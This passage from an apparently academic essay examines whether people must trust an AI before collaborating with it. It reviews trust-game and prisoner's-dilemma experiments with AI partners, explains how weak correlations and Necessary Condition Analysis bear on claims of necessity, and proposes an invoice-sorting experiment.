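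In this experiment, answering yes was the cooperative move, so anyone who cooperated was counted as trusting the algorithm. Participants also had little to lose, because the points were worth nothing.

### An AI that wants what is best for itself

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, came closer to varying goodwill itself. They gave 400 Americans ten tokens each and let them send any number to another player. The experimenters tripled whatever they sent, and the other player could return any amount. Some participants read that the other player was a "partner" who "wants what's best for you", and others read that it was an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them".

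| Description of the other player | Tokens sent to a human | Tokens sent to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what is best for you | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Wants what is best for itself | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Participants sent as much to a well-meaning AI as to a well-meaning human, but they were more suspicious of a selfish AI than of a selfish human. Telling participants that the other player was highly skilled at the game made less difference than telling them the player was well-meaning. This fits Balliet and Van Lange's view that beliefs about goodwill matter when interests conflict.

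People still sent the selfish AI about a third of their tokens on average. Some of them may have cooperated without trust, but the results cannot show this because Samson and Zaleskiewicz used the number of tokens sent as their measure of trust. Participants may also have expected even a selfish player to return something, and they risked little money because all ten tokens together were worth ten pence.

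### Language models as partners

Some recent experiments have used language models, which can talk to the other player. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports on 1,152 people who took part in social dilemmas that allowed communication. The AI agents had a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though they sometimes broke promises made before the game. This suggests that dependable kindness is not enough to draw that level of cooperation. Players may have exploited the cooperative agents, as Americans exploited Karpus and colleagues' AI, but confirming this would require a record of what each player expected.

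*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) compared the choices people made with AI and human partners in five games. In all five, people facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs. One was a coordination game, so the problem may not be limited to games where a player can gain by exploiting the AI.

The experiments by Karpus, Bazazi, Mutzner and their colleagues recorded both predictions and choices, but their computer players were much simpler. These players copied human cooperation rates, chose at random or followed a fixed rule, and none could talk. People who use chatbots every day may expect a language model to behave differently.

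### People who cooperated with an AI they expected to defect

Players who expect an AI to defect and cooperate anyway could show that trust is unnecessary. Karpus and colleagues published counts that show how many such players there were in the American experiments, but do not discuss them separately in their main results.

| Game | Expected the AI to defect | Cooperated anyway | When cooperating pays more than defecting |
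|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 8 (16%) | Never |
| Trust game, first player | 46 | 31 (67%) | If the AI's chance of cooperating is above 43% |
| Chicken | 30 | 16 (53%) | If the AI's chance of cooperating is below 40% |
| Stag hunt | 21 | 8 (38%) | If the AI's chance of cooperating is above 50% |

The high rate in the trust game is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants could only predict cooperation or defection. Someone who thought the AI had a 45% chance of cooperating would have predicted defection, but letting the AI decide would still have earned her 0.45 × 70 = 31.5 points on average, slightly more than the 30 she could keep by stopping. Her limited trust in the AI would have been enough to make the risk worthwhile.

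In the game of Chicken, distrust is a reason to cooperate, just as a driver who sees a reckless car lets it go first. A player who is sure the AI will defect gets 20 points by cooperating and nothing by defecting. Cooperation therefore does not always require trust, even when interests conflict.

Something similar can happen in groups that share a goal. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha et al., 2022), groups of six contributed to a common target over ten rounds. A group that missed the target had a 90% chance of losing all the money its members had kept. Participants wrongly believed that artificial agents contributed less than people, yet mixed groups reached the target about as often as all-human groups (69% and 67%). In a separate part of the study, participants programmed agents to play for them,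 and 41% chose rules that made up for low contributions by others. People who expect little from the rest of the group may contribute more to make up for it.

The prisoner's dilemma is the hardest test, because a cooperator gives up 30 points whatever the AI does. In other experiments, the share of people who cooperated despite expecting defection was close to the American 16%. Rounded percentages from Japan imply that nearly a fifth of participants who expected the AI to defect cooperated with it. Bazazi and colleagues' figures, which combine human and AI partners, imply 17% to 21%, depending on the partner's gender label. They call this "unconditional or irrational cooperation" and suggest that some of these players may think defection is wrong.

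Participants in Mutzner and colleagues' study also played a single prisoner's dilemma after the group game. Between 10% and 20% of all players cooperated even though they predicted that their partner would defect. That is probably about a third of those who predicted defection. But the partner was a member of their earlier group, and not necessarily the AI.

Among Americans who expected their partner to defect, those playing with a human cooperated about as often (7 of 41, or 17%) as those playing with an AI. Cooperation without trust was therefore no more common with AI. The correlation between expectation and choice was weaker with AI partners (0.39) than with human partners (0.53), almost entirely because some people trusted the AI and exploited it.

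A few of the eight Americans may have misread the game or answered carelessly, though all had passed a test of the rules. Others may have thought the two predictions almost equally likely and hoped for the better one. Karpus and colleagues asked participants how confident they were, on a scale from 50% (a random guess) to 100% (certain), and the data are public. The best counterexample would be someone who was certain that the AI would defect and still gave up 30 points, worth 60 cents, to cooperate with it.

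## What a weak correlation can show about necessity

A correlation of 0.3 between trust and willingness can occur whether or not trust is necessary, but Kural and colleagues took a correlation of this size as a sign that people may not need cognitive trust to collaborate with AI.

### Two groups with the same correlation

Suppose a researcher asks two groups of 200 people whether they trust an AI, then records who collaborates with it.

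| | Collaborate | Do not collaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: trust the AI | 90 | 90 |
| Group 1: do not trust it | 0 | 20 |
| Group 2: trust the AI | 65 | 35 |
| Group 2: do not trust it | 35 | 65 |

To get the correlation between two yes-or-no answers, she multiplies the counts diagonally, subtracts one product from the other, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

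- Group 1: (90 × 20 − 90 × 0)/√(180 × 20 × 90 × 110) = 1,800/5,970 = 0.30
- Group 2: (65 × 65 − 35 × 35)/√(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 3,000/10,000 = 0.30

In Group 1, nobody collaborates without trust, as the precondition view predicts. In Group 2, 35 people do, so trust is not necessary. Whether trust is necessary depends on how many people collaborate without it, and the correlation does not give that number.

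The correlation in Group 1 is weak because half of the people who trust the AI don't use it. They may prefer to work alone, or have nothing for it to do. Their choices show that trust is not sufficient for use, but not whether it is necessary. If 198 people trusted the AI and 99 of them used it, while two other people neither trusted nor used it, the correlation would be only 0.10 and trust could still be necessary. Trust can also be unnecessary when the correlation is strong. If 95 of 100 people who trusted the AI used it, and five of 100 people who didn't trust it also used it, the correlation would be 0.90, but those five would show that trust is not necessary.

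A weak correlation between accurate yes-or-no measures of trust and collaboration rules out the claim that trust is both necessary and sufficient. If it were, everyone who trusted the AI would collaborate, nobody else would, and the correlation would be 1.

With yes-or-no answers, a reader who knew the correlation, how many people trusted the AI and how many collaborated could work out how many people gave each of the four combinations of answers. Kural and colleagues used two five-point scales, which allow 25 combinations, so many different sets of counts fit the same correlation and totals.

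Even the zero in Group 1 doesn't prove that trust is necessary, because no sample is large enough to rule out every exception. If 14% of all people who don't trust the AI would collaborate with it, a sample of 20 of them would still contain no collaborators about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence would take a sample of about 300 people without trust, with no collaborators among them.

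### How precise the 0.3 is

With 98 people, the true correlation could be quite different from 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of shared variance. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, its margin of error is lopsided, so the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed converting it to another scale first:

1. Convert the correlation: *z* = ½ ln((1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3)) = 0.3095.
2. Find the standard error, which depends on the number of people: 1/√(98 − 3) = 0.1026.
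3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.108 and 0.511.
4. Convert both ends back with *r* = (e^(2*z*) − 1)/(e^(2*z*) + 1), which gives 0.11 and 0.47.

The 95% interval for the correlation therefore runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, or from 1% to 22% of shared variance. It does not account for Kural and colleagues' removal of two outliers or for any flaws in the questions.

Random error in people's answers usually weakens a correlation. For example, a participant who would rate her trust at 3 on most days may choose 4 today. A scale's reliability is the share of variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people. To estimate the correlation without this error, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If both of Kural and colleagues' questions had a reliability of 0.7, the estimate would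 rise to 0.3/√(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.43, and the interval would become 0.15 to 0.67.

The reliability of 0.7 is an assumption, because Kural and colleagues asked only one question about each attitude and so could not check whether people answered similar questions consistently. Single questions may well be less reliable than that. Jiang and Wang (2026) measured trust with two statements in *Addicted to AI?* and found a reliability of 0.69, which implies only about 0.53 for one statement alone. If both of Kural and colleagues' questions were that unreliable, the corrected correlation would be 0.57. With scales as reliable as those in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (0.94 for trust and 0.97 for intention), the correction would hardly change the observed correlation, giving 0.31.

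Some errors push the correlation up instead. A person in a good mood may give high answers to both questions, and someone who has just said she would collaborate may feel she ought to report some trust. Dividing by the reliabilities makes this problem worse.

Kural and colleagues' participants also mostly rated their trust at 3 or 4. A narrow range weakens a correlation. Height, for example, would predict success at basketball poorly among players of nearly the same height. If the standard deviation of trust was 0.8 and would have been 1.2 with a more varied set of models, their ratio *u* is 1.5. The usual correction gives *ur*/√(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)) = 0.45/1.055, or 0.43 again.

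This correction is valid only if the same straight line continues below the observed ratings. If people stop collaborating altogether once trust falls below 2, the line bends where Kural and colleagues had the fewest ratings. In the invented Group 1, a researcher who recruited only people who trusted the AI would miss all 20 people who didn't, and only their behaviour can show whether trust is necessary.

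Measurement error can also create false counterexamples. Suppose 5% of the 90 trusting collaborators in Group 1 tick the wrong box on the trust question. Four or five people will then appear to collaborate without trust, although nobody does. A researcher can adjust a correlation for such mistakes, but she has to go back to the participants to find out which counterexamples are real.

### Common causes and reverse causation

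Trust and use can also be correlated even if trust has no effect on use. Suppose people's opinion of how useful an AI is correlates at 0.55 with their trust in it and at 0.55 with their willingness to use it. If nothing else links trust and willingness, they will correlate at 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30, even though changing trust alone would change nobody's willingness.

Usefulness often predicts use better than trust does. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) reports a survey of 1,254 students, faculty and administrative staff. With other factors held constant, usefulness predicted how intensively people used AI with a coefficient of 0.322, and trust did so with a coefficient of 0.106. In another model, use predicted trust with a coefficient of 0.108. Because 0.106 and 0.108 are nearly identical, one could cite the survey equally well as evidence that trust encourages use or that use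 builds trust.

Researchers usually decide which factor influences which before they analyse their data, and data from a one-time survey can fit either direction. In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022), a study of voice assistants, trust affected college students' intentions through perceived usefulness and their attitude towards the assistants. *Factors influencing medical students' adoption of AI educational agents* likewise starts from the hypothesis that trust makes an AI seem more useful. *Psychological factors associated with Chinese users' adoption of AI-generated health education* models the reverse, with usefulness raising both trust (0.409) and intention (0.289).

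A common cause can also make trust look necessary when it isn't. Suppose everyone who distrusts an AI also finds it useless. None of them will use it, so a researcher will find nobody who collaborates without trust, but they might be avoiding the AI only because they find it useless. If they came to find it useful but distrusted it as much as before, some might start using it.

Reverse causation is most misleading when people have used an AI for some time. Suppose 100 people start using an AI they do not trust. After six months, 60 have come to trust it and the other 40 have stopped using it. A survey at that point would find a perfect correlation, because everyone who trusts the AI uses it and nobody else does. That result fits the claim that collaboration does not last without trust, but in this example trust was not necessary to start, since all 100 people began without it.

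### Necessary Condition Analysis

*Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* (2016), by the management researcher Jan Dul, introduced a method for testing necessity directly. Dul argued that correlation and regression are not appropriate for testing whether something is necessary but not sufficient, because they describe an average trend, while NCA examines the edge of the data.

The researcher plots each person as a point, with trust on the horizontal axis and collaboration on the vertical one. People who collaborate a lot with little trust would appear in the upper left corner. If trust is necessary, that corner is empty. A ceiling line separates the empty corner from the points and marks the most collaboration that anyone reached at or below each level of trust.

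Suppose the highest willingness to collaborate was 2 among people who rated their trust at 1, 3 among those who rated it at 2, and 5, the maximum, among those who rated it at 3. The ceiling then rises in steps. The empty space above it is 3 units high between trust ratings of 1 and 2, and 2 units high between 2 and 3, so its area is 3 + 2 = 5. Both scales run from 1 to 5, so the whole plot has an area of 4 × 4 = 16. The effect size, *d*, is the empty share of the plot, here 5/16, or about 0.31. By Dul's rule of thumb, an effect below 0.1 is small, one from 0.1 to 0.3 is medium, and one from 0.3 to 0.5 is large. Researchers usually treat a condition as necessary only if *d* is at least 0.1.

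A corner can also be empty by luck, especially if few people have low trust. To check this, the researcher shuffles the willingness ratings among the participants thousands of times and counts how often an equally large corner is still empty.

The two invented groups have the same correlation, but NCA gives an effect size of 1 for Group 1 and 0 for Group 2.

The method can also detect conditions that matter only at certain levels. ERIM's *Logic and terminology*, a guide to NCA, defines a necessary condition as a level of something that must be present for a given level of the outcome. In the staircase example, people with a trust rating of 1 can still be slightly willing to collaborate, but nobody with a rating below 3 is very willing.

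### One person can change the result

Because the ceiling depends on a few extreme points, one person can move it far. If someone in the staircase example rated her trust at 1 and her willingness at 5, the effect size would fall from 0.31 to 0. That drop would be correct if she meant her answers, since she would be a counterexample. But she might have clicked at random. If 25 of 500 respondents click at random on two five-point scales, about four will combine a trust rating of 1 or 2 with a willingness rating of 4 or 5.

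Becker, Richter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Must-have, or maybe not?* that this problem grows with sample size, because extreme answers become more likely. They distinguish two versions of a necessity claim. The strict version is that the outcome never occurs without the condition, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weaker version is that the outcome typically does not occur without the condition, which allows exceptions.

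Researchers who hold the weaker version sometimes delete exceptions. Becker and colleagues describe a 2022 study of whether people buy sustainable clothing only if they intend to. The study's researchers removed nine of 833 respondents, all of whom had reported low intentions but high purchases, and then found that intention was necessary. Under the strict version, the removed respondents were counterexamples to that finding.

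Becker and colleagues propose keeping everyone in the data and redrawing the ceiling several times, allowing from 0% to 5% of the points above it. They then compare how quickly the empty corner grows with how quickly it would grow if the points were spread evenly over the plot. If allowing 1% of exceptions opens up a large corner, the condition is probably typical of the outcome, though not strictly necessary. Applied to trust, this could support the claim that people rarely collaborate without it, which an employer might find more useful than knowing whether one person in a thousand does.

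### Studies that tested trust for necessity

Jiang and Wang used NCA to study AI dependency among 565 students in Chinese teacher-training programmes. They defined dependency as turning to AI by default, finding it hard to work without it, and accepting its answers without checking them. The students reported their own behaviour. The trust statements were about whether AI's answers are accurate and reliable, so they measured cognitive trust.

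| Factor | Correlation with dependency | NCA effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Attachment to AI as if to a person | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Trust in AI | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Confidence in one's own AI skills | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| AI use among one's peers | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Impulsivity had the strongest correlation with dependence on AI but no necessity effect, so some of the least impulsive students were among the most dependent. Peer use had the weakest correlation but was the only statistically significant necessary condition. Jiang and Wang advise caution about that result because nearly all the students had peers who used AI, which left few students without such peers for comparison.

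In Kural and colleagues' study, trust correlated more strongly with dependency than with willingness, yet it did not count as necessary for dependency. Its effect was below the usual minimum of 0.1, and randomly shuffling the data produced an empty corner at least as large 23% of the time. People could apparently rely heavily on AI without believing much in its accuracy.

This is evidence against the claim that people need a moderate amount of trust, but it hardly tests the claim that they need at least some. Trust averaged 4.87 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.04, so the lowest possible score was almost four standard deviations below the average. Each trust score was the average of two seven-point statements, so possible scores were half a point apart, or 8% of the scale. If students with a trust score of 1 had reported no dependency and some with a score of 1.5 had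 reported the maximum, *d* would also have been about 0.08.

Some other surveys have found trust to be necessary, for example for people to intend to use driverless delivery vehicles or to be satisfied with customer-service chatbots. A fairly high score required only a level of trust below the middle of the scale. Intending to use an AI or being satisfied with one is also different from using it when a mistake could cause harm.

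Other researchers have applied NCA to AI without testing trust. *Symmetrical and asymmetrical insights into student adoption of AI-enhanced digital educational systems* (Zhang, Liao and Zhou, 2026) found that usefulness was the only significant necessary condition for Chinese university students to strongly intend to use AI learning systems. The effect was small, and ease of use predicted intention more strongly.

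For *Sufficient and necessary conditions for ChatGPT adoption in medical education* (2026), Chew, Wong and colleagues surveyed 146 medical students in Malaysia about their intention to use ChatGPT. They left out trust because they thought it overlapped with perceived risk. Perceived risk had no significant effect on intention in their regression model, but it came out as a necessary condition in the NCA (*d* = 0.234). Taken literally, this result means that students must see some risk in ChatGPT before they can strongly intend to use it, and Chew and colleagues call perceived risk an indispensable prerequisite. It seems more likely that students who want to use ChatGPT have tried it and noticed its mistakes. If so, reassuring them about the risks would not put them off.

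An empty corner therefore needs a causal explanation, just as a correlation does. *Determinants of Learners' Continuance Intention in Informal Video Learning*, a study of learning from YouTube in which trust had only a very small necessity effect, warns that such patterns are not evidence of causal necessity.

### What a genuine counterexample needs

Counterexamples avoid part of this problem. If someone collaborates with an AI she doesn't trust, the claim that nobody does so is false, whatever led her to do it. But it is hard to be sure that she doesn't trust it and that her choice counts as collaboration in the relevant sense.

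A single low rating is poor evidence that a user has low trust in an AI. Before she makes any decisions, researchers could ask her several questions about her trust in this AI for this task, and how many of its next 20 answers she expects to be right. If she rates her trust at 1 but expects 19 correct answers, she has misread a question or means something else by trust. The researchers should also decide in advance how low a score must be to count as low trust. Otherwise, someone who thinks trust is necessary can say of any user that she must have trusted the AI a little.

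She also needs something to lose, which the participants who followed the always-wrong adviser in Jones and colleagues' study did not have. The eight Americans who cooperated with an AI they expected to defect risked money, but some may have thought it was almost as likely to cooperate.

Finally, she must be free to refuse, which rules out a developer whose employer requires her to use a coding assistant. A fair alternative would let her do the task herself or ask a person, in a reasonable amount of time and without a penalty. The students who turned to AI because they dreaded asking a teaching assistant are a borderline case.

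An accountant who distrusts an AI and checks its work on all 600 invoices refutes the claim that all collaboration requires trust, but not the claim that people need trust to leave an AI's work unchecked. To refute the second claim, researchers would have to find someone who expects serious mistakes but uses the output unchecked, even though she could have done the work herself. Such a person may exist, but she might be hard to tell apart from someone who is careless or likes taking risks.

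### An experiment to separate the views

Researchers could also create low trust on purpose. One experiment in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* partly did this by varying the integrity of three AI applications, with about 90 people for each application. For a virtual assistant, average trust was 2.83 with low integrity and 5.09 with high integrity, and average intention to use it was 2.92 and 5.22. Changing how honest an AI appears can therefore change both trust and intention to use it. But participants may also have expected a dishonest assistant to be less useful, and the experiment measured whether they intended to use it, not whether they used it.

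A better test would give everyone the same AI and let them choose whether to use it or work alone. Participants might sort invoices for pay, using the payoffs from the earlier example about checking: 10 for a correct output, −40 for an error they miss, and either 3 or 8 for a check that always finds the error. Working alone would be worth 1 instead of 2, to make the differences clearer. Before choosing, a random half of the participants would see ten correct past answers from the AI, and the other half would see six correct and four wrong ones. All the answers would be real and selected from the same long record, and the researchers would explain the selection afterwards.

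The AI's actual accuracy, the value of a correct output and the cost of a check would then be the same for trusting and distrustful participants, and only their expectations would differ. If trusting participants came to expect errors in 5% of outputs and distrustful participants in 40%, the most profitable choices would be as follows.

| Errors expected | When a check costs 3 | When a check costs 8 |
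|---|---|---|
| 5% | Use unchecked (7.5) | Use unchecked (7.5) |
| 40% | Use and check (3) | Work alone (1) |

The three views lead to different predictions about distrustful participants when checking the AI takes little time or money. If trust is a precondition, they will work alone, even though they could earn more by using the AI and checking it. If trust mainly changes how closely people check, they will use the AI about as often as trusting participants but check it far more. If trust only makes collaboration easier, some will use the AI, but fewer than in the trusting group. When checking takes a lot of either, most distrustful participants should work alone whichever view is right, so an experiment that tested only this case would make trust look necessary.

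Participants would rate their trust after seeing the ten answers and before choosing, and would learn nothing more about the AI's accuracy until the end. Using the AI therefore could not have raised the trust they reported, and random assignment would rule out earlier opinions of AI as a common cause of trust and use. The experimenters would record each check rather than rely on participants' reports.

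Usefulness is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because people who expect more errors from an AI will also expect less benefit from it. The experiment can keep the value of each correct output the same, but it cannot separate cognitive trust from expected accuracy, since the two are nearly the same thing. In a second version, researchers could tell all participants that the AI is right 80% of the time and vary only what they read about its maker's honesty. Any difference in use would then come from trust in the maker's motives or from doubts about the 80% figure. The researchers could measure those doubts by asking participants how many errors they expect.

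A few participants will choose carelessly, and the experimenters need to estimate how many. They could add an option that nobody has a reason to pick, such as paying for a check and then discarding the AI's output. If 2% of participants picked it, a similar share of those with very low trust might use the AI through carelessness, or about three people out of 150. Carelessness would be a hard way to explain ten or more, especially if they made the same choice again in a second round.
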